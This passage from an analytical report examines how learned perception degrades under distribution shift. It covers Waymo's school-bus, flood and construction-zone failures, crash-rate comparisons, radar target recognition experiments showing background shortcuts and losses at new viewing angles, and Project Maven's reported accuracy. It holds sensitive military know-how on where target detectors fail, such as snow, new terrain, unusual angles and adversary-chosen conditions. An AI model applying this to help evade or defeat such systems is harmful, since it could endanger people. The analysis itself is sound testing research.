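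At least one later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Fixing the software's predictions could not have prevented this, because the remote assistant, who was there as a safeguard, made the mistake.

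In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, with most of the incidents under review occurring after the fix. Waymo responded that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). If so, later changes may have worked better than the first fix.

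The first step of the loop is probably the weakest. A driverless car has no human driver whose disagreement could reveal a mistake, so the developer needs some other sign of one. Much of the evidence of mistakes around school buses came from outside the company, because Austin's school buses have cameras that film passing cars, and the schools complained. An armed force has no outside party like the school district to report mistakes, and its data links may fail in combat.

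### Perception at night and in bad weather

Researchers can use public image collections to measure directly how much darkness and weather harm perception. ACDC, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2021, has 4,006 street images divided about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. A model has to label every pixel as road, car, person or another class. The score for each class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area that the two cover together. The overall score is the average over classes.

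DeepLabv2, an older network, was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of daytime street scenes in good weather. It scores about 70 percent on other Cityscapes images, but about 38 percent on ACDC, a collection of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night. Part of the drop could come from the ACDC images being harder. But HRNet, a stronger network, reached about 75 percent after training on labelled ACDC images, so the images contain most of the information a model needs.

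Labels from the bad conditions aren't always necessary. A 2023 method called MIC trains on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images. It hides patches of each unlabelled image and trains the model to predict their labels from the surroundings. It scores about 70 on ACDC. A 2024 method called Rein, which adapts a large pretrained vision model using only Cityscapes labels, scores about 78, though the pretraining images came from the web and very probably included plenty of snow and darkness.

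Night is usually still the hardest of the four conditions, even for the better models, although darkness had little effect on performance in BDD100K's simpler task of naming the objects in an image.

More training data can't restore what the sensor failed to record. Fog scatters both the light that reaches a camera and a lidar's laser pulses. Radar gets through fog much better but gives a coarser picture. Many automated cars carry all three sensors for this reason, so scores on camera images alone may overstate how much fog degrades the whole vehicle's perception.

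Crash records give some hint that light matters on the road too. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles by conditions. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash than the human-driven ones in most conditions, but at dawn and dusk their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent. The study included cars with driver-assistance systems, which a person supervises, and crash records alone can't show that perception caused the crashes.

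### How many miles without a death

Deaths on the road are so rare that a safe record over a short distance means little. A simple bound makes this precise. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

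(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a detector finds the target in all of 300 independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 1 percent.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that its death rate is no higher, a fleet has to drive

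3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of passing the test, because it would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would pass about 74 percent of the time.

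When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. The fleet has since grown much faster than his estimate implied. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, which is nearly the RAND distance.

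Whether Waymo's record includes any deaths depends on which deaths count. NBC Bay Area described a multi-car wreck in San Francisco in early 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after another car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. National death rates include people who die in crashes that someone else started, so excluding such deaths from Waymo's count would make the comparison unfair. With one death, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, or nearly 580 million with two deaths.

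The bound also assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate, and neither assumption holds well for a fleet. All the cars run much the same software, so a fault can show up in several of them on one day. Each software release can also change the failure rate. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but they drove none of those miles on the release that caused the school-bus fault, which came out the next month.

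Near-identical frames from one flight wouldn't count as independent trials of a military detector either.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Less severe crashes are more common, so they allow firmer comparisons. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. The figures by city for crashes with any injury are as follows.

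| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little between cities, but the human benchmark varies more than threefold, so the percentages depend heavily on how Waymo builds that benchmark.

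The benchmark starts from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. The figures for serious injuries have no such correction, so if anything they understate the reduction.

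The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five cities gets much snow. The human drivers include drunk and tired ones, so a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard.

IIHS did its own analysis of Waymo's mileage and federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. The crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, the newest city, it was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small.

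The San Francisco result is far from Waymo's 90 percent. The two figures cover different years, and the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes in all four cities combined, IIHS found an 81 percent reduction, very close to Waymo's.

Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among comparable crashes, someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless ones and 66 percent of those with human drivers. If only driverless cars with passengers are counted, the driverless figure rises to 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. They can't explain why Waymo reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

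The federal data have other gaps. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for its competitors. Operators also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang found that in at least 18 percent of crashes where an airbag had gone off, the description didn't mention the airbag. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

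*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the more general objection that dividing crashes by miles is not enough, because a fair comparison also depends on the benchmark, the geography and the operational design domain. That is right, but Waymo's method accounts for much of this, and an outside group got a similar result for injuries. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the surface streets where they operate.

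### Rare situations

A driverless car with a low average crash rate can still make serious mistakes in rare situations. The best-known case involved Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. Cruise later said in its recall that the software had classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, with the woman still underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet, according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*, and California then banned Cruise from its roads. Brad Templeton, an autonomous-vehicle veteran cited by EVwire, thinks Cruise wasn't to blame for the first collision but handled the aftermath and its dealings with regulators badly.

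Pulling over after a minor crash is sensible in nearly every other case. To anticipate this one, the developers would have needed to imagine a person trapped under the car. No operational design domain (ODD) defined by streets and weather would have excluded that situation.

Waymo has also had failures in unusual road conditions. On 20 April 2026 an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo had no software fix ready, so on the same day it narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood.

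Freeway construction zones have been harder to handle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and resumed service on 25 June.

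On 17 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", after further construction-zone encounters on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The benchmark in Waymo's safety comparison excludes freeways, so the good results on surface streets were not evidence about freeway construction zones.

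Several of these failures came after a correct detection. The car at the flood had detected the water, and the August 2025 bus fault affected cars that had already stopped for the bus. According to the recall report, the construction-zone failures came from both missed recognition and software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Some of these systems would have passed a test that measured only perception accuracy. A military test should also score what happens after a correct detection, including what the operators do with it.

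A crash in an unusual situation doesn't always reveal a fault in the driving system, either. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. A careful human driver might also have hit the child, perhaps harder. Investigators would have to reconstruct the crash to judge that, because crash rates don't show what would have happened in an individual case.

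Waymo's record is good evidence that a system that relies on learned perception can be very reliable in a bounded, mapped area, with remote staff to help and engineers who can change the software or withdraw the cars within days. It is much weaker evidence of general robustness, because the company declines to drive in many of the hardest conditions. An army usually cannot avoid difficult conditions, such as roads the enemy has dug up.

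A military can write an operational design domain for a detector that lists the terrain, seasons, sensors and viewing angles for which test results exist, with the number of independent trials behind each. Testers could then present the system with conditions just outside that list, such as the first snow of the year, and measure how often it warns the operator that it has left its domain.

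## Military target recognition under the same kinds of shift

To draw up such a list, a developer needs test results from military sensors, and few of those are public. Most of the open evidence comes from radar images of parked vehicles. These images are enough to check several of the civilian findings directly, including those on shortcuts and new locations. For systems in use, the only public evidence is scattered remarks by officials and journalists.

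### Radar images and the MSTAR benchmark

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radio waves. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes, which gives as much detail as a much longer antenna would. SAR works at night and through cloud, so it is useful for military surveillance.

A SAR image is harder to read than a photograph. The brightness of each spot shows how strongly it reflects radio waves back to the sensor, and interference between echoes adds grainy speckle. A vehicle casts a radar shadow where it blocks the pulses from reaching the ground. The top of a tall object is closer to the radar than its base, so it appears shifted towards the sensor, an effect called layover. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, warn that methods developed for photographs do not always transfer to SAR without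 adaptation.

Automatic target recognition software detects and classifies military objects in sensor data. In the classical design, which Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993, the software first discards ground that obviously contains no target. It then rejects false alarms among the remaining regions, and finally classifies the vehicle in each region still left.

The best-known public benchmark, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), mainly tests the naming step. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced it in the 1990s. It has images of ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank and the ZIL-131 truck. Each image is a chip, a small picture cropped around one vehicle, so an MSTAR score doesn't count a detector's missed vehicles or false alarms.

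In MSTAR's standard operating condition, networks train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, measured down from the horizontal, and classify images taken at 15 degrees. Extended operating conditions differ more from the training data, for instance with a larger change of angle. Networks now score about 99 percent in the standard condition, which is close to an in-distribution test. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that most of MSTAR's public images come from a single grassy location, and that more than half of SAR target recognition studies still use MSTAR.

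Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods scored well on the MSTAR benchmark by using the clutter, meaning the radar reflections from everything except the target. The clutter was identical in the training and test images. They cautioned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes these warnings and the work that followed. Belloni and colleagues blanked out the clutter around the vehicles, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent. Blanking out the vehicles instead lowered it to 27 percent. The classifier had not trained on blanked images, so the blanking was itself a distribution shift and may explain part of both losses. Geng and colleagues replaced the clutter in the test images with other clutter, and accuracy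 fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

### Recognizing a vehicle from the ground around it

Shaya avoided the blanking problem by training a separate network for each kind of input: whole images, images with a square over the vehicle set to zero, and images with everything outside such a square set to zero. Each network was a ConvNeXt-Small pretrained on ordinary photographs. Shaya tested each network on images with the same masking as its training images and averaged each result over three training runs.

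The experiments used MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection from China's National University of Defense Technology. Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR as a harder and more varied replacement for MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle (cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles) in five scenes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| What the network saw | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
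|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Nothing (guessing) | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the MSTAR test with the vehicle removed, the network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time from only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Removing a smaller square, which left more of the nearby ground visible, gave almost the same result. The ground revealed the vehicle, much as the edges of an X-ray revealed the hospital. Outsiders cannot say exactly why, because the details of how the Air Force collected the images are not public.

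MSTAR therefore contains two sets of cues, and a network can score far above chance using either one. The 99.1 percent score can't show which set a network uses when both are present. A developer would need to move the vehicles to different ground to find out.

ATRNet-STAR makes that test possible. Its standard split randomly assigns 70 percent of the images to training and the rest to testing, so every scene appears in both sets. The background was again a strong cue, and a network given only the background, with a square masking the vehicle, scored 63.3 percent. Shaya also checked whether the square's position could have revealed the vehicle type, and a network given only the position scored 5.2 percent.

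For the scene-change test, the network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil, then classified vehicles in a factory, a city and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8 percent on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent on the new scenes. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8 percent, with gains in all three. The background was therefore misleading the network in the new scenes, as Liu and colleagues had suspected.

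With the vehicle removed, most of the signal was probably in the ground itself rather than in the vehicle's radar shadow. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, the shadow is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is high, so its tip may fall outside the masked square and help to identify the vehicle. But if shadows explained the high scores, they should have given at least some help on the new scenes too, where the score for background alone was 6.9 percent.

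However, removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points that the network lost. A network trained and tested on images with the background masked still dropped from 94.7 to 30.8 percent. The masks may be part of the reason. They left a square 80 pixels wide visible, but the typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of the visible area was still ground. Nearby objects can also change a vehicle's own radar image, for example by covering part of it. A developer who cuts out the background should expect a modest improvement and will still need images from the new kind of scene.

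As in WILDS, some of the drop could be because the new scenes are harder. The standard test gives a rough check, because it divides the same images differently and about 80 percent of them come from the factory, city and woodland. The network trained on every scene scored 90.8 percent overall, so even if it got every sandstone and bare-soil image right, it must have scored about 88 percent on the other three scenes. That figure is inflated, because images of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical and a random split puts them in both training and test sets. But a network can clearly learn to name vehicles in these scenes, so most of the drop is likely to be an effect of the shift.

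### A foundation model trained on radar images

Pretraining a network on radar instead of photographs might make it focus more on the vehicle. Shaya tested this with SARATR-X, a foundation model trained to predict hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images.

SARATR-X and ConvNeXt both scored 99.1 percent on whole MSTAR images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent, about 6 points more than ConvNeXt. On the standard ATRNet-STAR test, it beat ConvNeXt by 4 points with the vehicle removed and by half a point on whole images. Testing only on whole images, as the ordinary benchmark does, would have missed the difference. SARATR-X may do better with the vehicle removed because predicting hidden parts of radar images teaches a model a great deal about terrain texture, but Shaya has not tested this.

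Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. The results establish only that SARATR-X can get more information from the background alone. On the new scenes, hiding the background raised SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points, from 16.8 to 26.1 percent, and ConvNeXt's by 8.0 points. The difference would probably be larger if SARATR-X relied much more on the background when the vehicle was visible.

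These tests also do not establish which model is better after a change of scene. ConvNeXt was 6 points ahead in Shaya's test, but SARATR-X was 3 points ahead in the official one, so the ranking depends on the training settings. Neither model came close to usable accuracy in either test. As in pathology, specialist pretraining did not guarantee robustness.

### Gaps in viewing angle

An aircraft often can't choose the angle from which it sees a target. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four depression angles in ATRNet-STAR and tested them on the angles left out, to measure how much worse they perform at a new angle. Each network had 230 training images per vehicle type, however many angles the images came from.

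Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Accuracy varied widely around these averages, as the results for networks trained at a single angle show. Where the training and test angles are the same, the accuracy figure comes from images held out of the training set.

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
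|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | 89.2 | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 82.8 |

A 15-degree gap cost about 17 points between 30 and 45 degrees, but nearly 48 points from 45 to 60. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the brightest reflections change fastest at steep angles. Simple geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows. On flat ground, an object of height *h* has

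shadow length = *h* / tan(angle)

layover shift = *h* × tan(angle)

Between 45 and 60 degrees, the shadow shortens from 1.0 to about 0.6 times the height, while the layover shift grows from 1.0 to 1.7 times the height. The shadow changes much more at shallow angles, shrinking from 3.7 times the height at 15 degrees to 1.7 times at 30. Layover is therefore the more plausible cause of the trouble at 60 degrees, though nobody has tested either explanation.

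Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. A network trained only on images from 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent when tested at 45 degrees. Replacing a third of its images with images from 15 degrees and another third with images from 60 degrees lowered the score to 66.6 percent, even though the training angles now lay on both sides of the test angle. With so few images, each one from a distant angle takes the place of one from a closer angle. Variety might help a developer with far more data, but Shaya did not test this.

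The standard MSTAR test, with its two-degree difference, provides almost no information about losses of this size. A tester who knows the likely flight paths can calculate the angles in advance and check how far each is from the nearest training images. ATRNet-STAR has images only every 15 degrees, so testers can't use it to measure how accuracy changes over smaller gaps.

### When the library is missing a few vehicles

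Armed forces compare new radar images with a reference library, which may hold many images of common vehicles but only a few views of a rare one. Shaya simulated such a library with 30 vehicle types that had training images from two angles, A and B, and 10 that had them only from A. All the test images came from angle B. Shaya repeated the experiment so that each type lacked training images from B once.

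| Angle A → angle B | Accuracy when no type had images at B | Accuracy on missing types when the other 30 had them | Accuracy on those 30 types | Missing types given the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 26.4 |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0 | 28.7 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4 | 9.0 | 68.6 | 89.5 |

Adding images from angle B for 30 vehicle types, most of the library, made the network worse at recognizing the types that still had none from that angle. At the largest gap, accuracy on those missing types fell from 22.4 to 9.0 percent, and in nearly all of its mistakes the network named one of the 30 types. It had probably learned to use the look of angle B as a cue for those 30, because every training image from that angle showed one of them.

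The overall score would hide this. In the third case, average accuracy over all 40 types is about 54 percent, up from 22.4 percent without any images at angle B. A programme manager would see a large improvement from the new images, even though the network had become much more likely to label a rare launcher as a common truck. Shaya describes these errors as confident, but the experiment counted only the names the network gave and did not measure its confidence.

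Shaya proposes a simple safeguard. Because the collection angle is always known, software can calculate how far it is from the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle, and pass the new image to an analyst if the gap is large. The check has to cover every vehicle that might be in the area, because the network will usually name one that is well covered in the library. If a poorly covered launcher could be anywhere in a region, analysts may have to look at a great many images of trucks.

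These results come from one network design and one radar foundation model, each with a single set of training settings, although a small network trained from scratch relied on MSTAR's background in the same way. Shaya used only the strength of the radar echoes, not their phase or polarization, which some military systems may use. The scene and angle results are for civilian vehicles, and the training sets were small. The losses may be larger or smaller in a military system, but a developer can repeat the masking test on their own data with two extra training runs.

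### Cameras and synthetic images

Public military research on camera-based detection is mostly about training detectors with very few images. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work for TNO and FOI, the Dutch and Swedish defence research organizations, in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*. They note that most methods for handling new domains come from image classification. A detector must also draw a box around each object, and a shift can affect the boxes and the class labels differently.

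One common method trains a network until a second network can no longer identify which domain an image came from. In object detection, the objects may fill only a small part of the image, so this method mostly removes differences between backgrounds rather than between objects. Other methods use models like CLIP, which may suit thermal cameras poorly because CLIP was trained mainly on colour images.

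Synthetic images provide more data and allow controlled experiments. A tester can change only the weather or only the lighting in a simulated scene and measure the effect on the detector. However, the result depends on how faithful the simulation is, and in the ImageNet comparisons, robustness to synthetic changes only weakly predicted robustness in real conditions.

Detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones. This synthetic-to-real gap is a distribution shift in which the simulator is the old domain and the camera is the new one. In several studies reviewed by Hofmeijer and colleagues, making synthetic images more varied helped more than making them more realistic. Adding a few real images often helped a great deal.

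Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, measured this at TNO with 15 types of military vehicle, such as the Leopard tank and the BTR-80 personnel carrier. They collected 959 real photographs from the web and kept 449 for testing. Their score, mAP50, combines precision and recall across all vehicle types. It counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

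A detector trained only on computer-rendered images, 150 of each vehicle, scored 26.6 percent, while one trained on eight real photographs of each scored 62.9 percent. The researchers then combined the real photographs with rendered images and with pictures from FLUX, an image generator they had fine-tuned on the same photographs.

| Training images | With 8 real photographs per type | With 24 real photographs per type |
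|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and FLUX | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, rendered and FLUX guided by 3D outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Detectors trained on eight real photographs of each vehicle type, plus every kind of synthetic image, did almost as well as detectors trained on 24 real photographs alone. The reduction in labelled photographs is smaller than it looks, because the researchers used another ten real ones of each type to choose the best version of every detector, so the eight-photograph detectors depended on 18 in total.

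Nobody knows for certain why so few real images help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that the real images may correct shortcuts that exist only in the synthetic ones, such as a rendering artefact that happens to appear with one type of tank. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. If so, a few real images could adjust those layers without the network relearning the simple features.

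The TNO test is encouraging for developers but gives little evidence about performance in a new theatre. The real training and test photographs came from the same web collection, and most were close-up views in which the vehicle was easy to find. Spotting a distant vehicle under trees from a drone is a different problem. The researchers expect that flaws in their generated images, such as poor blending between vehicle and background, could matter more when objects are small.

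Landmine detectors have been tested on a real change of location. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 detectors for two types of mine in ordinary colour images. The training images, which show realistic replicas, came from Italy. A separate test set came from the United States, with different slopes, camera angles and mine colours. The best mAP50 was 90.8 percent on the Italian test images and 79.9 percent on the American ones, and different detectors achieved the two scores.

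Part of the apparent loss in earlier tests on these images came from the American labels, which Lekhak and colleagues found had the two mine types swapped. Correcting the swap raised the average score of one family of detectors by about 25 points, with no change to the detectors' outputs. A military tester who sees scores collapse on data from a new unit or ally should check the labels before concluding that the model is at fault.

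### An Air Force missile detector

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental target recognition program. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but was 90 percent confident.

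If both figures describe the same outputs, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 65 percentage points, which is within the range measured for satellite-image models under the heaviest simulated cloud. The low accuracy is also easy to believe, given how much a large change of angle reduced the radar networks' accuracy.

But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, and Simpson did not say how much each contributed. He gave no sample size and no accuracy figure for the original conditions, and he did not say whether "right" meant finding a missile, identifying it or both. He blamed the training data and may well be correct, but showing that would require training a model on suitable data and testing it on the same images, and the public account includes no such test.

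### Project Maven

Since 2017, the Pentagon's Project Maven has applied computer vision to drone video and, later, to satellite images. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes its first deployment, in December 2017, at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. After a few days, the software correctly identified about 60 percent of objects such as people, cars and types of building. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80 percent.

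Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said that the new location had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, and animals that had not appeared in some of the footage. This is a small covariate shift, and the improvement agrees with the civilian evidence that a little local data can help a lot. The public account doesn't include how the team measured accuracy. If the team tested the software on video very similar to the clips used for retraining, 80 percent would be too high an estimate for another location.

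Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven gives a less favourable account. According to the summary in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

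The two accounts may describe different places. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) cites Manson's reporting that Maven arrived in Somalia, Iraq and Syria in the same month, and that its models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. If that is right, training on local footage did not prevent a poor start in Somalia.

Both accuracy figures could be true of the same software. Suppose a video contains 100 people and vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also raises 100 false alarms. Its recall is 80 percent because it found 80 of the 100 objects, but its precision is 44 percent because 56 percent of its detections are wrong. An official might quote the recall while an operator notices the precision.

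The most widely quoted Maven figures come from the war in Ukraine. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT*, relays a Bloomberg report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60 percent and fell to 30 percent in snow. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says the algorithms also performed poorly on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

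A 30-point loss in snow would be large even compared with the losses in WILDS. York doesn't say how accurate soldiers were in snow, however. If their accuracy also fell by 30 points, the images were harder for both soldiers and the model, and better training data might not help much. If soldiers still recognized most of the tanks, the images contained enough information and the model failed to use it. The report also omits the number of images, the types of sensor and whether Maven's training data included snow.

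Some evidence suggests that developers could reduce such losses. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises, with development and testing in 90-day cycles. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it across different conditions. Probasco's account of this case has no accuracy figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

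Newer reports on Maven mostly don't measure recognition accuracy. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which is a measure of speed. The system displays data and manages strikes, while separate vision models do the recognition, and the article gives no accuracy figures for those models.

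MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced computer-vision models for Maven, now has formal evaluation criteria and a standard document for describing models, called a model card. The agency has accredited two models, one of them from its own Maven programme. Developers have very probably retrained or replaced the models behind the 2024 figures, so Maven may now get more than 30 percent right in snow, but this doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

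## How an opponent who adapts changes the evidence

Maven reportedly had trouble with snow, a natural change in conditions, but an enemy who learned of this weakness could choose to move when it snows. Civilian benchmarks such as WILDS do not include such choices.

### Natural and chosen shifts

A benchmark such as WILDS estimates a model's average loss on a new distribution *Q*:

*L*(*f*, *Q*) = average loss of model *f* on examples drawn from *Q*

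*Q* might be a new hospital or a later year of satellite images. It stays the same whichever model the researchers test, so the shift is natural. An opponent can make the distribution depend on the model:

*Q\** = the distribution in the set *S* for which *L*(*f*, *Q*) is highest

*S* contains every distribution that the opponent can bring about with its vehicles, money and terrain. The opponent chooses the shift to *Q\**. If a natural distribution is also in *S*, the loss under *Q\** is at least as high, because the opponent could have picked the natural one. In that case, a benchmark result is a lower bound on the worst harm an opponent could do, which may be much higher. A real opponent may not find *Q\**, since it rarely knows the model in detail.

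DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for proposals for a research programme, explains why tests with random noise can't replace tests against an attacker. An input may be so improbable under a noise model that testers can safely ignore it, yet an attacker may be able to produce it reliably.

Koh and colleagues describe a data distribution as a mixture of domains. An opposing army can change each domain's share of the mixture by moving its vehicles from fields into woodland, or add a new domain by painting them.

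Suppose a detector is 90 percent accurate in condition A and 40 percent accurate in condition B. If a share *q* of encounters happens in B, its average accuracy in percent is

90 × (1 − *q*) + 40 × *q* = 90 − 50*q*

When B makes up 5 percent of encounters, the average is 87.5 percent. If the opponent raises that share to 60 percent, the same model's average falls to 60 percent.

The two separate accuracies are still correct after the move, so a tester who reported them can recalculate the average for any new mix, which isn't possible from the 87.5 percent alone. As long as the opponent can only change the mix, accuracy can't fall below 40 percent, the figure for the worse condition. Worst-region scores like those in WILDS are therefore more useful here than averages.

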